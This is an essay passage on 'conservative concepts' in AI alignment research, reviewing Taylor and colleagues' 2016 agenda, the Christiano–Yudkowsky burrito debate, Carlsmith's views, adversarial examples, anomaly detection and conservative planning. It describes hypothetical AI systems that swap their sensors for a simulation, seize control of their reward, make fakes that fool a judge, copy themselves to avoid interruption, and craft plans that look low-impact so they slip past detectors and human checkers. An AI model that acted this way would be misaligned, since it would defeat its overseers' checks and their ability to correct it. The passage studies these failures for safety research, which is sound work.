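They suggest starting from a state *G* in which there is certainly a sandwich, for instance because the system watched someone put it there. The system summarizes each state *S* as a short list of numbers, φ(*S*), and prefers states whose summaries are close to that of *G*. In simplified form, the score is

*U*(*S*) = −‖φ(*S*) − φ(*G*)‖,

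where the double bars mean distance, so the best possible score is zero. If φ contains only the current sensor readings, A and B score the same. Taylor and colleagues would choose φ to help predict what the system would observe after further actions. If it moved the camera, the sandwich in state B would turn out to be printed on paper, so a summary that predicts well has to distinguish B from A.

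In state C, the system has unplugged the camera and scale and connected itself to a simulation that responds to every action just as a real room with a sandwich would. No later observation distinguishes C from A. Just before the switch, though, the system could still have looked and found no sandwich, so its summary was far from A's. The paper's tentative solution is to prevent φ from changing much in a single step. For example, in made-up units, if the summary before the switch is 10 away from A's and φ can change by at most 2 per step, C's summary is still at least 8 away from A's, so C scores badly. The paper describes this approach as plausible but unfinished. It doesn't obviously stop a system that enters the simulation gradually.

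A conservative boundary around causes depends on how well the system models those causes. If its model doesn't represent isotopes, the system treats iodine-131 and ordinary iodine as the same ingredient, and making the concept narrower won't separate them.

### Screwdrivers and sandwiches

Taylor and colleagues give their screwdriver learner far more data, with 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. Even this much data may not rule out an extremely tiny screwdriver, because the other objects might include thousands of hammers and spoons but no screwdriver too small to hold. The example also doesn't depend on an exotic danger, since tiny screwdrivers may be cheaper and easier to make, and ordinary cost-cutting would then be enough to produce them.

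At the opposite extreme, a perfectly minimal concept leaves the system unable to make any new screwdriver. This failure hurts nobody, and the operators notice it immediately. They will probably loosen the concept until the system produces something, but they may not notice as quickly if they loosen it too far.

Taylor and colleagues want "a pretty average screwdriver", and a boundary alone doesn't guarantee one. Suppose the examples are between 5 and 40 centimeters long and the concept accepts that range. A system that minimizes cost makes a 5-centimeter screwdriver with the thinnest shaft, softest steel and smallest handle the concept allows. Each measurement falls within the range of the examples, though perhaps no example combined them all. If ten measurements varied independently and the system picked from the cheapest 1% on each, a random screwdriver would match it on all ten about once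 in 10²⁰ draws, so the 10,000 examples would almost certainly include none like it. The concept has to limit combinations of properties as well as each property separately, or the system has to search less hard for the cheapest option.

In the 2016 talk that MIRI published, Taylor used sandwiches to explain the problem to a general audience. She said that an extremely small, extremely large or toxic sandwich may technically be a sandwich but is unlikely to have the usual practical uses of one. She was willing to accept that a conservative system might reject some good sandwiches, because letting through a toxic or bizarre one would be a riskier mistake.

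A concept can wrongly reject many good options and still be useful. Suppose there are 1,000 possible sandwiches, of which 900 are good. A strict concept accepts just 50 sandwiches, all of them good. It wrongly rejects 850, which would be a terrible result for an ordinary classifier, but the person still gets a good sandwich. A looser concept accepts all 900 good sandwiches and one toxic one. If the system chose at random, it would serve the toxic sandwich about once in 900 lunches. If it chooses the cheapest sandwich and the toxic one is cheapest, it serves that one every time, so a very low error rate gives little protection when a system searches for the highest-scoring option.

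Rejecting good options is a bigger problem when the operators need something new. Taylor's examples of suitable tasks include curing cancer, and a concept of "medicine" that closely fits existing medicines might exclude the cure. The operators could instead leave the choice of medicine open and be conservative about the result by asking for patients who resemble healthy people. The concept would then not directly limit how the system reaches that result.

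### Christiano's objections

Christiano's two objections of March 2016 were about the burrito problem. In the first, Christiano (2016) proposed that the system make whatever is most likely to be a burrito, given its uncertainty about what the word means. Suppose it assigns a probability of 60% to "any warm filled tortilla" and 40% to "a warm filled tortilla made only from familiar ingredients". An ordinary burrito satisfies both definitions, so it is certain to count. One containing botulinum satisfies only the broader definition, so it has a 60% chance of counting. The system therefore makes the ordinary burrito without anyone having to mention poison, even though it thinks the broader definition is more likely to be right.

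Yudkowsky had replied that the system might push freshness far beyond its examples. Whether it does depends on the form of its uncertainty. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to age limits of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 hours. A seven-hour-old burrito then has a 40% chance of being within the limit. A one-hour-old burrito is certain to be within it, so making it fresher gains nothing. But if the system instead estimates that each chemical trace of aging slightly lowers the odds of a positive label, it can keep improving those odds by removing traces until the food is unlike anything a person has eaten.

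The proposals differ even without such a slope. Suppose the system can represent isotopes, but none of its definitions of "burrito" mentions them. A burrito containing iodine-131 would then be as certain to count as a burrito as an ordinary one would, and the system would choose between them based on cost or convenience. A conservative learner that stays close to its examples on every property it represents would exclude the iodine. Christiano had noted that his approach, like Yudkowsky's, needs a good distribution over what people might mean.

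In his second comment, Christiano (2016) thought the burrito page ran together two situations. In one, the operators have only their examples, and in the other they also have a judge, a process they can run to decide what is a burrito. He argued that when they have a judge, a system that it rewards can learn what is definitely a burrito and make that. Researchers might still study conservative concepts to understand what the system has learned, but they wouldn't have to build conservatism in. The argument also casts doubt on Yudkowsky's alternative, because a concept too hard for the system to learn from a judge may not be any easier to learn from ten examples.

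Christiano considered Yudkowsky's optimism about generalizing from examples defensible, though he disagreed with it. He also considered it defensible to doubt that anyone could build a good enough judge, since even his own approach would require progress on several big research problems. He was less persuaded that the system would make serious mistakes even with a good judge, and thought researchers could leave much of the work of avoiding them to the learning algorithm. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said that a conservative system would be at a significant disadvantage compared with an unrestricted one. He preferred to look first for better ways of training systems to imitate people.

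Yudkowsky had asked what would stop the system from seizing control of its reward or using poisons unknown to the judge's builders. The argument about rewards has a gap here, because real burritos may earn a high reward without earning the highest one. If the judge approves 99% of real burritos and 100% of some convincing fakes, the system does better by making the fakes. Christiano's conclusion follows only if the judge is good enough that fakes don't earn more than real burritos, which he had assumed. Yudkowsky gave reasons to think such a judge would be hard to build, but he didn't show that it was impossible.

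Christiano thought the judge would have other advantages besides greater resources. It could assess the steps of a plan before the system took them. It could also inspect the system's computation and change the training to make that computation easier to understand. If the system could never foresee an error in the judge's estimates, maximizing the expected verdict would amount to maximizing the expected quality of the burrito. The remaining danger is that the system thinks of something specific that the judge doesn't think of.

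The two approaches could work together. An object that fools a good judge is probably unusual, so a system that stays near approved examples would have fewer chances to find it. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky developed this combination in their exchange. Christiano thought experience would show which parts of the problem learning could handle. Yudkowsky feared that nobody would be able to test the important part in time, since a small model can appear to learn a concept perfectly when it is tested on the same kind of problems it was trained on.

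### Whether trained systems acquire human-like concepts

Researchers now train AI systems on vast amounts of human writing, which has given them much more evidence about how learned concepts generalize. Some of this evidence has made Yudkowsky's examples look dated. In 2008, he illustrated the kind of mistake he attributed to Hibbard by describing someone who trains a neural network on winning and losing chess games and expects it to play well. Readers later pointed out under the essay that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, now uses a neural network trained on board positions. But the rules of chess determine who has won, so Stockfish's success is better evidence for learning from reliable feedback than for trusting a system to extend a concept that nobody can check.

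The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up the broader question in an essay he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods give AI systems a messy mix of strange drives, and that these will lead to catastrophe once the systems are powerful enough.

Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect more human-like concepts than this. AI systems learn from human writing at an early stage, so they probably represent ideas such as honesty and helpfulness before developers start shaping how they behave. Evolution could not shape human motives around an existing concept of genetic fitness, because early humans had no such concept. Researchers who look inside models often find representations that people can recognize, though he notes that these may also be the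 easiest to find. Fairly basic training also produces good behavior that mostly carries over to somewhat unfamiliar situations. He doesn't think these reasons settle the matter, because a system can understand honesty without being motivated by it, and he finds it plausible that present systems make decisions in quite alien ways.

He mainly argues that safety may not require an exact match between an AI's concepts and a person's. A classifier can recognize cats in new photographs reliably enough even if its concept of a cat differs from a person's, but he suspects that the match has to be much closer when a system searches for the most catlike image possible. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. That AI might still act honestly in every dangerous situation it encounters, much as two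 people with slightly different ideas of honesty agree about everyday situations. He hopes that honesty can serve as a filter that rejects certain actions, rather than as something the AI tries to maximize.

A burrito-making system resembles the one that creates the most catlike image, because both search for an object that scores well. Using the concept only as a filter would help, but a system with a powerful search can still find ways through it. The looser sandwich concept was also a filter, and the system found the one toxic sandwich that passed. Carlsmith recognizes this problem, which alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbor. An AI with a strong aversion to lying may find a way to cause the same harm without doing anything that counts as a lie. This especially worries him when the AI has very many routes to serious harm, so he wants developers to restrict its options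 as well as its motives.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to "constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment", because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith quotes this passage from the book's online supplement, along with a comment in which Yudkowsky describes the likely failure as a goal that is partly right in training but whose maximum outside training is far from what the developers hoped for. This is the same problem as in the tiny screwdriver example, but it applies to an AI's whole set of goals.

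Carlsmith answers that the change in conditions needn't be so large. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. He also objects to arguing, as Yudkowsky did in 2008, from the number of rules that fit the training data. On its own, that argument would predict failure even where machine-learning systems generalize well.

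This success is good evidence that training on human material gives systems some of the inductive bias that Yudkowsky thought they would lack. It is weaker evidence about maximization, because much of it comes from systems responding to situations that people gave them. Researchers don't agree on how to test for the difference. Carlsmith notes that current image generators produce quite reasonable pictures when asked for the most catlike image possible. He leans toward a harsher test, in which researchers repeatedly adjust an image to raise the probability that a network classifies it as a cat, though he finds it unclear which method reveals the network's real concept. The equivalent test for burritos would be to search for the object that the system rates most highly as a burrito and then check whether it is safe to eat.

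## Training methods the 2016 agenda considered

The first training method Taylor and colleagues discuss for conservative concepts is searching for whatever a classifier rates most highly, which they call the naive approach. They then cover six other methods in little more than a page and find a weakness in most of them.

### Building what a classifier rates highest

In the naive approach, developers collect labeled objects and train a classifier to estimate the probability that a new object is, for example, a screwdriver. The system then searches all the designs it can describe, including kinds of objects that nobody collected for training, and builds the one with the highest probability.

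Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how small a change can mislead a classifier. They started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labeled a panda with about 57% confidence. For each number in the image, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved it in that direction by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. In symbols, the change was

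η = ε × sign(∇ₓ*J*),

where *J* is the network's error on the correct label, ∇ₓ*J* describes how that error responds to each number in the image, and ε is the size of the step. A person sees the same panda as before, but the network labeled the new image a gibbon with 99% confidence. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. In the talk that MIRI published, Taylor used this one to show that edge cases already occurred in existing systems.

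Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. A linear classifier multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds the results. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and every input changes by 0.01. If each change is in the direction that raises the score, the total rises by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.1. If the original score is −3, which corresponds to a probability of 5%, the chosen changes raise the probability to 99.9%, while the random ones leave it near 5%. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. Someone who tests a network on random variations could therefore miss a serious error that a search for harmful changes would find almost immediately.

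The training set doesn't prevent this because it lacks the relevant negative examples. A classifier learns where a category ends from its negatives, so they have to resemble the ones it will be given in use. In an ordinary test they do, since the test images come from the same kind of source as the training images. In a search for the highest score, the negatives that matter are the ones the classifier wrongly rates highly. Ordinary photographs don't include images such as a panda overlaid with a faint pattern computed from a network's errors. Developers also can't fully prepare for such cases, because which images fool a network depends partly on how its training turns out. A second classifier is only a limited check, since networks with different designs and training data often misclassify the same adversarial examples.

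A tiny screwdriver is a strange object, unlike the altered panda, which still looks like an ordinary picture. "Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled", a 2015 paper that Taylor and colleagues also cite, is a closer parallel. In it, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune describe images that people can't recognize but that networks label with high confidence.

### Adding adversarial examples to the training set

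An obvious fix is to generate adversarial examples, label them correctly and train on them too. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a network that classifies handwritten digits, computing new adversarial examples throughout training and giving them the same weight as ordinary ones. A network of this kind misread 89.4% of adversarial digits without the extra training and 17.9% with it. Its average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%, so confidence was of little use for spotting errors. Training with random noise of the same size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions.

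Each new digit kept the label of the original image without anyone checking it, because a small change shouldn't turn a 3 into an 8. With food, a small change can matter a great deal. A lethal dose of botulinum toxin by mouth is roughly 70 micrograms for an adult, or about one part in four million of a 300-gram burrito. If a poisoned burrito kept the label of the safe one it was made from, the classifier would be trained to classify both as safe.

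A person would have to label such cases instead, and Taylor and colleagues expected many of the weird ones to be hard for people to judge. They added that many models, including the neural networks of the time, still had other adversarial examples after training on many correctly labeled ones.

In the comments on Arbital's page, a reader suggested that adversarially trained classifiers might find more conservative boundaries. This is partly true. Adversarial training keeps the label steady within a small distance of every example, so a slightly altered hammer is less likely to pass as a screwdriver. But it also keeps the label steady around the positive examples, which can widen the concept there, and it doesn't directly constrain objects far from all the examples.

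Radial basis function networks come closer to what Yudkowsky wanted. They score an input by its distance from stored reference points, so an input far from all of them gets a low score. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that switching to such networks can significantly reduce vulnerability to adversarial examples, while general remedies such as averaging several models did not. They also saw a tension between resisting adversarial examples and keeping networks easy to train, since networks that behave linearly are easier to train.

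Robust image classifiers are still much less accurate than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares the two on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The robust models label between 50% and 84% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.58% for the ordinary reference model. When an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 4 steps on a scale of 255, the robust models' accuracy is between 26% and 64%. Protection against one attack also may not carry over to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine types of attack in which accuracy against the worst attack fell below random guessing. The title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) states that a robust classifier need not sort images as people do, so even success against attacks might not be enough for a conservative concept.

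### Inverse reinforcement learning

In inverse reinforcement learning, a system learns from a person's behavior on a task instead of from labeled objects. It infers a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, that would explain the person's actions, and then acts to maximize that reward. By 2016, researchers had used the method to fly model helicopters as well as human pilots and to teach robots tasks whose objectives are hard to write down.

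Taylor and colleagues objected that a basic version of the method would still learn a simple dividing line between good and bad outcomes. Maximizing the learned reward would then lead to edge cases, just as maximizing a classifier's score does.

Suppose a cook puts 150 grams of beans in every burrito because the tortillas can't hold more. "More beans are better" and "150 grams is best" explain this behavior equally well, and the first is simpler. A system that learned the first rule would fill a much larger tortilla with as many beans as it could hold. Another thousand burritos from the same kitchen wouldn't help distinguish the two rules, because the cook could never add more than 150 grams.

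The method also assumes that the person's behavior nearly maximizes some reward. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that people are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral". If the cook sometimes forgets to wash the knife, a system that treats the behavior as nearly ideal may infer that the cook doesn't think a clean knife is worth the effort. Other researchers had begun to model such mistakes, but a system needs some way to tell a mistake from a preference.

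### Generative adversarial training

Generative adversarial training addresses the lack of negative examples more directly. Developers train what Taylor and colleagues call an actor and a critic against each other. The critic learns to distinguish the actor's objects from real positive examples, and the actor learns to make objects that the critic misclassifies as real. After training, the developers use the actor to produce new objects.

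If the actor starts producing tiny screwdrivers, they immediately become negative examples for the critic, which learns to reject them, so nobody has to anticipate them. Training also gives the actor no incentive to make something more screwdriver-like than any real screwdriver, because its objective is to match the examples.

But the critic may detect differences that the actor cannot remove. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that lacks the exact shades of paint used on the example screwdrivers, so the critic can recognize everything the actor makes by its color.

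The usual mathematics of the method shows why this is a problem. If the critic sees as many real objects as fakes, its best estimate of the probability that object *x* is real is

*p*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)),

where *p*(*x*) is how often *x* occurs among real examples and *q*(*x*) is how often the actor makes it. No real screwdriver has the actor's paint, so *p*(*x*) is zero for everything the actor makes. A well-made screwdriver in the wrong shade of red scores zero, and so does a tiny one. The critic is right both times, but its scores no longer tell the actor which is better. The result is much the same as with a perfectly minimal concept.

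The developers could remove color from the critic's input, but they would then be deciding for themselves which differences matter. If they removed everything about the handle's surface, the critic would also fail to detect lead in the paint.

A critic can also notice too little. In their discussion of imitating people, Taylor and colleagues describe a critic that understands grammar but not content, so the actor learns to write grammatical answers that may be false. In her talk, Taylor asked whether the critic has to be smarter than the actor, and by how much, since a smarter actor could make changes too subtle for the critic to notice. For screwdrivers, the critic would have to be very sensitive to dangerous differences and insensitive to harmless ones.

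### Matching only the important features

Taylor and colleagues next suggest that the system learn which features of the examples are important and make new objects that match the examples only on those features. One way to find the features is to train an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress a description into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the original from that list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the list has to keep what the examples have in common and the main ways they differ. A second model then generates objects whose lists resemble those of the examples.

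This could solve the paint problem, because a screwdriver in a slightly different red still matches if the list doesn't record the exact shade. The system could also make something new without copying every scratch on the originals.

However, very different objects can have the same list. Suppose a scan consists of a million measurements with 256 possible values each, which takes 8 million bits, and the autoencoder compresses it to 20 numbers of 32 bits each, or 640 bits. On average, each list then corresponds to 2⁷⁹⁹⁹³⁶⁰ possible scans. Almost all of those scans are meaningless noise, and a well-trained network will map most of the noise to lists unlike those of real screwdrivers. But a system that searches for cheap designs with the right list can fail by finding a single bad design that has it. Taylor and colleagues raised this possibility, noting that an autoencoder may have adversarial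 examples of its own, "weird" things that it treats as matching the training data.

The features that help with reconstruction also may not be the ones that matter to people. A poison that makes up one part in four million of a burrito has almost no effect on how accurately the network reconstructs the burrito. Color has a much larger effect, so the network's learned representation may include the color and omit the poison. Developers could give extra weight to traces of unfamiliar chemicals, but they would have to know that such traces matter.

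### Adding anomaly detection

Anomaly detection flags data that comes from a different source than the normal data. Taylor and colleagues thought a good detector could strengthen many of the other methods. For instance, the actor could propose a screwdriver, and the detector could block it if it looked too unusual.

They pointed to Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2016), in *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection*, as an example of current work. The input is a collection of unlabeled data, most of it normal, along with a set of patterns, which are properties that an object either has or lacks. Training consists of estimating how common each pattern is. For a pattern *h*, the method computes

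*f*(*h*) = *P*(*h*) / *U*(*h*),

where *P*(*h*) is the share of normal objects that have the pattern and *U*(*h*) is the share that would have it under a reference distribution, usually a uniform one. The detector flags an object if it has any pattern for which *f*(*h*) is at or below a chosen threshold.

Suppose the reference distribution spreads screwdriver lengths evenly from 0 to 100 centimeters, and 3,000 of 10,000 examples are between 20 and 25 centimeters long. That pattern has *P* = 0.3 and *U* = 0.05, so *f* = 6 and the pattern is common. If no example is under 5 centimeters, the pattern "shorter than 5 centimeters" has *f* = 0. The detector therefore flags a two-centimeter screwdriver and can report this rare pattern as the reason.

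Siddiqui and colleagues proved that, with enough data, a detector of this kind will probably flag every object with a sufficiently rare pattern. The result suits conservative concepts unusually well because the objects being checked don't have to come from the same source as the training data, so it still applies when a powerful search chooses the object.

It applies only to the listed patterns, though. Siddiqui and colleagues noted that the choice of patterns largely determines which kinds of anomaly the detector finds. If no pattern includes isotopes, a burrito containing iodine-131 can pass every check.

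Adding more patterns doesn't require much more data, at least when they are broad. For a finite set of patterns *H*, the proof requires at least

*N* = (2 / (ε²*U*ₘᵢₙ²)) × ln(2|*H*| / δ)

examples, where |*H*| is the number of patterns, ε is the tolerance around the threshold, δ is the allowed chance of failure and *U*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest reference share of any pattern. At δ = 0.05, going from a thousand patterns to a million raises *N* by only about 65%. But making the narrowest pattern ten times narrower raises it a hundredfold. A detector that could recognize a very specific combination of cheap materials and small dimensions might need far more screwdrivers than anyone has.

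The detector also becomes too strict if it has too many narrow patterns. Every new screwdriver has some exact combination of measurements that no earlier one had. If each such combination counts as a pattern, everything except the training examples looks anomalous.

Progress since then has been uneven. Two of Siddiqui's co-authors, Alan Fern and Tom Dietterich, who had told Taylor and colleagues about the insect slides, later worked on detecting "alien" objects from categories missing from the training data. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) reported that no existing algorithm could guarantee detection under general assumptions. On *MacrOData* (2026), a set of benchmarks for finding outliers in tables of data, large pretrained models perform best, though a few classical methods are still competitive. These benchmarks use collected or simulated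 datasets, and finding outliers in those is easier than stopping a system that searches for something the detector will miss. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) warns that even very large models can make overconfident mistakes on rare edge cases and adversarial inputs.

### Accepting only unambiguous positives

Finally, Taylor and colleagues suggested defining a conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive instances. A learner keeps every rule that fits its training data and accepts an object only if all those rules accept it, so it doesn't have to identify the correct rule.

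In Yudkowsky's number example, suppose the learner starts by considering only three rules that fit the person's seven answers: odd numbers, odd numbers from 3 to 19, and primes from 3 to 19. It accepts 7 because all three rules include it. It doesn't accept 9, which isn't prime, or 21, which only the first rule includes. The table shows what changes if the learner also considers the rule "only the listed numbers", meaning 3, 5, 13 and 19.

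| Number | Odd | Odd, 3 to 19 | Prime, 3 to 19 | Result with three rules | Only the listed numbers | Result with four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | accept | no | ambiguous |
| 8 | no | no | no | reject | no | reject |
| 9 | yes | yes | no | ambiguous | no | ambiguous |
| 21 | yes | no | no | ambiguous | no | ambiguous |

The fourth rule makes 7 ambiguous, along with 11 and 17, so the learner can no longer produce anything new. The person's answers are the same as before, and only the set of rules the learner considers has changed.

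The learner can ask about ambiguous cases. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced KWIK learning, which a commenter on Arbital connected with conservative concepts. Whenever the learner says "I don't know", it is given the correct answer, but a single wrong answer counts as complete failure. The learner says "I don't know" when the remaining rules disagree, and the correct answer then eliminates at least one of them. If the set of rules is finite and the labels contain no errors, the number of times this happens is therefore at most one less than the number of rules, or three times with four rules. If the learner asks about 7 and the person says yes, that eliminates "only the listed numbers" and also makes 11 and 17 unambiguous.

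The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the cases. This matters more here than in ordinary classification because a system that searches for extreme objects is somewhat like an adversary. Taylor and colleagues thought weaker guarantees were insufficient. For example, under suitable assumptions, one established method gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time, but a system that chooses what to build could end up choosing from the 5% of cases where the set leaves out the right label.

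The guarantee requires the right rule to be among those the learner considers. Otherwise, every remaining rule may accept a bad object. Suppose the person means the primes from 3 to 19 except 17. Once "only the listed numbers" is eliminated, the three remaining rules all accept 17, so the learner accepts it without asking.

Considering more rules makes it more likely that the right one is included, but it also makes more cases ambiguous. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, studied this trade-off in a system that translates questions into a formal language. The system answers only when every translation rule that fits its training data gives the same result. They proved that its answers are always correct if the right rule is among those considered, and that no method with the same guarantee could answer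 more questions. When they allowed a wider set of rules to simplify the calculation, the answers stayed correct but the system could answer fewer questions. Allowing for errors in the training labels has the same effect, because more rules then remain possible.

The system was tested on a small domain, a standard set of geography questions. It made no mistakes and gave complete translations for 59% of the questions, even though the data didn't fully meet the proof's assumptions. For instance, it could work out "area of Ohio" from "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa" by adding and subtracting what it had learned.

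At the other extreme, a learner could consider every possible rule about the numbers from 1 to 100. After seven answers, 2⁹³ rules remain, and half of them accept any given number the learner hasn't asked about. Every new number is therefore ambiguous, and the learner has to ask about all 93. A complexity limit avoids this, but someone has to set it. With the description lengths used earlier (3, 10, 13 and 27 bits), a limit of 20 bits excludes "only the listed numbers" and lets the learner accept 7. A limit of 12 bits also excludes the prime rule, so the learner accepts 9 and 15 too. At 5 bits, only "all odd numbers" remains, and the learner accepts 51. The limit serves the same purpose as the weight on size in the earlier score.

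A learner that asks when it is unsure may also have to ask a great many questions. Li and colleagues consider rules that require several yes-or-no properties at once, such as "cooked and fresh and boneless". With *n* possible properties, a learner that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" on the order of 2ⁿᐟ² times, while one that guesses makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes. For 40 properties, that is roughly a million questions compared with at most 41 mistakes.

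A burrito-making system could avoid most of these queries because it only has to find one object that qualifies, not classify every object it might be shown. For rules of this kind, it can require every property that all the good examples share. Any object with all those properties satisfies every rule that still fits the data, so the system doesn't need to make any queries. It would need them again for tasks such as painting every car on Earth, where it has to classify objects it didn't choose.

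Taylor and colleagues were more concerned about rules as complicated as those in a neural network. Efficient methods existed only for simple cases, such as small sets of rules or linear rules with few variables. If a method also had to work when none of the available rules was correct, the number of labels it needed could grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for linear rules. They suggested looking for methods that work with neural networks under different assumptions and can detect when none of the available rules describes the world well.

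## Conservative plans and the flagging of unusual steps

A conservative concept of a burrito restricts only the finished object. A system could make an ordinary burrito by taking over a restaurant, or by building self-replicating machines that assemble it atom by atom. Either burrito would fit the concept, but the machines would still exist after the burrito was made.

Operators could try to fix this by counting a burrito's history as one of its properties. If all the example burritos were made in kitchens, a learner that stays close to its examples might make burritos only in kitchens. However, the system would need information about how the examples were made, and the rule would cover only events that led to the burrito. It would not exclude a system that copies itself onto other computers in case someone interrupts it, then cooks the burrito normally in a kitchen.

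### What makes a plan conservative

Yudkowsky's answer on Arbital is to make the plan conservative as well. Other things being equal, a conservative planner makes a burrito by buying ingredients from a store and cooking them rather than by building nanomachinery (molecular-scale machines) to construct it. He suggests the planner might prefer shopping and cooking because they are more typical of how people make burritos, or because they are more similar to parts of plans that someone has already approved.

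These standards can conflict. Once a user has approved one nanomachine burrito, the next is familiar compared with past approvals but still very unlike what cooks do. If the system judges by past approvals, each new approval widens what it may do without asking. Yudkowsky doesn't choose between the standards.

Yudkowsky's other example is set in a game engine. The system watches human players running around and then has to get a box to the end of a room using a character that can fly. A conservative plan would keep the character on the ground, as the players did. Nobody has forbidden flying, and it might be faster, but it appears in none of the examples. Context disasters arise when a system gains a large range of new options, and he suggests that a sufficiently conservative system would keep to familiar ones even then.

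Neither example shows how to divide a plan into steps, and the division can change whether the plan is flagged. If buying one can of paint counts as a step, a system can buy a billion cans by taking only ordinary steps, although "buy all the paint on Earth" would be unprecedented as a single step. With a detailed enough description, though, every step is new, since nobody has ever lifted this particular can at this particular angle.

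Yudkowsky returned to the idea in a list of principles for corrigible systems, which are systems that people can correct or shut down. As he explained in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he wrote the list for a work of fiction, and a reader reposted it as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. Under its rule on conservatism, a system should use an ordinary banana, if one will do, instead of one genetically engineered for the purpose. The system should also avoid choosing the least surprising solution available, because anything at the extreme of low surprise may be weird in other ways, especially if the task itself is a little weird.

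### Avoiding unusual steps and reporting them

A system can use a measure of unusualness to generate plans with few or no unusual steps, or to report the unusual steps in its plan to the user. Yudkowsky was interested in both. Suppose that building a nanomachine is the way to make a burrito with the least impact and the fewest side effects. A system that only avoids unusual steps would have to accept a worse plan, while one that flags them would show the user the nanomachine step for checking before it acted.

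Flagging matters most for tasks such as curing cancer, where the familiar methods have already failed. A system limited to familiar steps can still combine them in new ways, but it can't use a technique that nobody has tried. The user might allow such a technique if someone can stop it. Arbital's *Low impact* calls such plans abortable. In a plan that uses nanomachines, for instance, every machine, including any copies, would have a quiet self-destruct option, so that starting the plan and then aborting it would together have little effect on the world.

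Using the same detector to choose conservative plans and to flag unusual steps creates a problem. If a system searches for plans in which the detector finds nothing unusual, the detector will also find nothing to flag in the chosen plan, even if the plan contains an unusual step that the detector missed.

The list in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* includes a component, separate from the planner, that asks a yes-or-no safety question about a solution. The system doesn't use the answer to shape what it produces. This component can safely be somewhat more capable than the planner. For example, the planner might consider only the next day, while the questioner asks about effects over the next year. The separation breaks down if the system responds to every warning by trying another plan until the warnings stop, because the answers then guide the search.

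### The pink cars and a faulty impact measure

Yudkowsky wrote that the purpose of conservative planning wasn't to cripple a system's abilities. He wanted it partly as a backup for other safety measures that might fail, and his example is the order to paint all cars pink. Suppose the system has an impact measure, which penalizes side effects, and ranks each plan π by

score(π) = *G*(π) − *c* × *I*(π),

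where *G* is how well the plan does on the goal, *I* is its measured impact and *c* is the weight on impact. Suppose also that the developers have made a mistake in *G*, so that it counts pink cars and extra cars raise the score.

A simple version of *I* counts how many things the plan affects. The trouble, as Arbital explains, is that every action has some minute effect on everything it can eventually reach. Even twitching a thumb very slightly shifts atoms on the other side of the galaxy. A weak system with a crude model of the world wouldn't represent these effects, so the measure could work well in testing. A more capable system would find that every plan has the same maximum impact, *I*ₘₐₓ, and the formula would become

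score(π) = *G*(π) − *c* × *I*ₘₐₓ.

Subtracting the same amount from every plan's score doesn't change how the plans rank. The system therefore behaves as if it had no impact penalty, and it chooses the plan that turns all the matter within reach into pink cars.

That plan contains steps such as taking stars apart to make more cars and paint. A check for unusual steps only has to compare each step with how people paint cars, without adding up the plan's effects on distant atoms. People have never taken stars apart to paint cars, so that step would probably count as non-conservative, and the system wouldn't carry it out automatically.

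Each measure can catch plans that the other misses. A working impact measure should penalize a plan to buy all the paint on Earth, even though each purchase is ordinary. But both measures depend on how the system describes the world. If it classifies dismantling a star as "obtaining raw materials", the step resembles an ordinary part of car manufacturing.

### Checking by users

The more operators rely on conservatism to prevent such disasters, the more any loophole in it matters. Yudkowsky called conservatism a "mission-critical component" in that case. He proposed two further safeguards but saw difficulties with both.

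One approach is to have users check unusual steps, and any unusual results the system expects, before it acts. This uses up human attention. In the discussion of *Low impact*, Yudkowsky imagined a team of ten checkers who could each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day without getting sloppy, for a total of 40 detailed checks and 400 quick ones. If a catastrophic act ranked 1,000th on the system's list of possible problems, the team wouldn't reach it that day. If they gave every item a detailed check, they would reach it on day 25, and the system would have to wait. Yudkowsky feared that any procedure strict enough to catch the disasters would also raise a huge number of false alarms.

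A critic in the same discussion thought a system could learn what to flag by predicting which changes people would call problematic. Suppose the system can't learn the concept of an important change but can learn the simpler concept of a big change, and 1% of big changes are important. It can then give every big change at least a 1% chance of being important, so it should do no worse than a system with a separate measure of size. The same argument applies to unusual steps, which a system could treat as one clue that a user might object.

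Yudkowsky replied that a system trained this way might learn a peculiar version of the concept that fails when its options next expand, and that people could have more confidence in a rule they understood explicitly. The critic agreed that the main test would be the change from a weak system with dumb plans to a smarter one with cleverer plans, some of which might be optimized to appear low-impact. Neither had evidence from systems of that kind.

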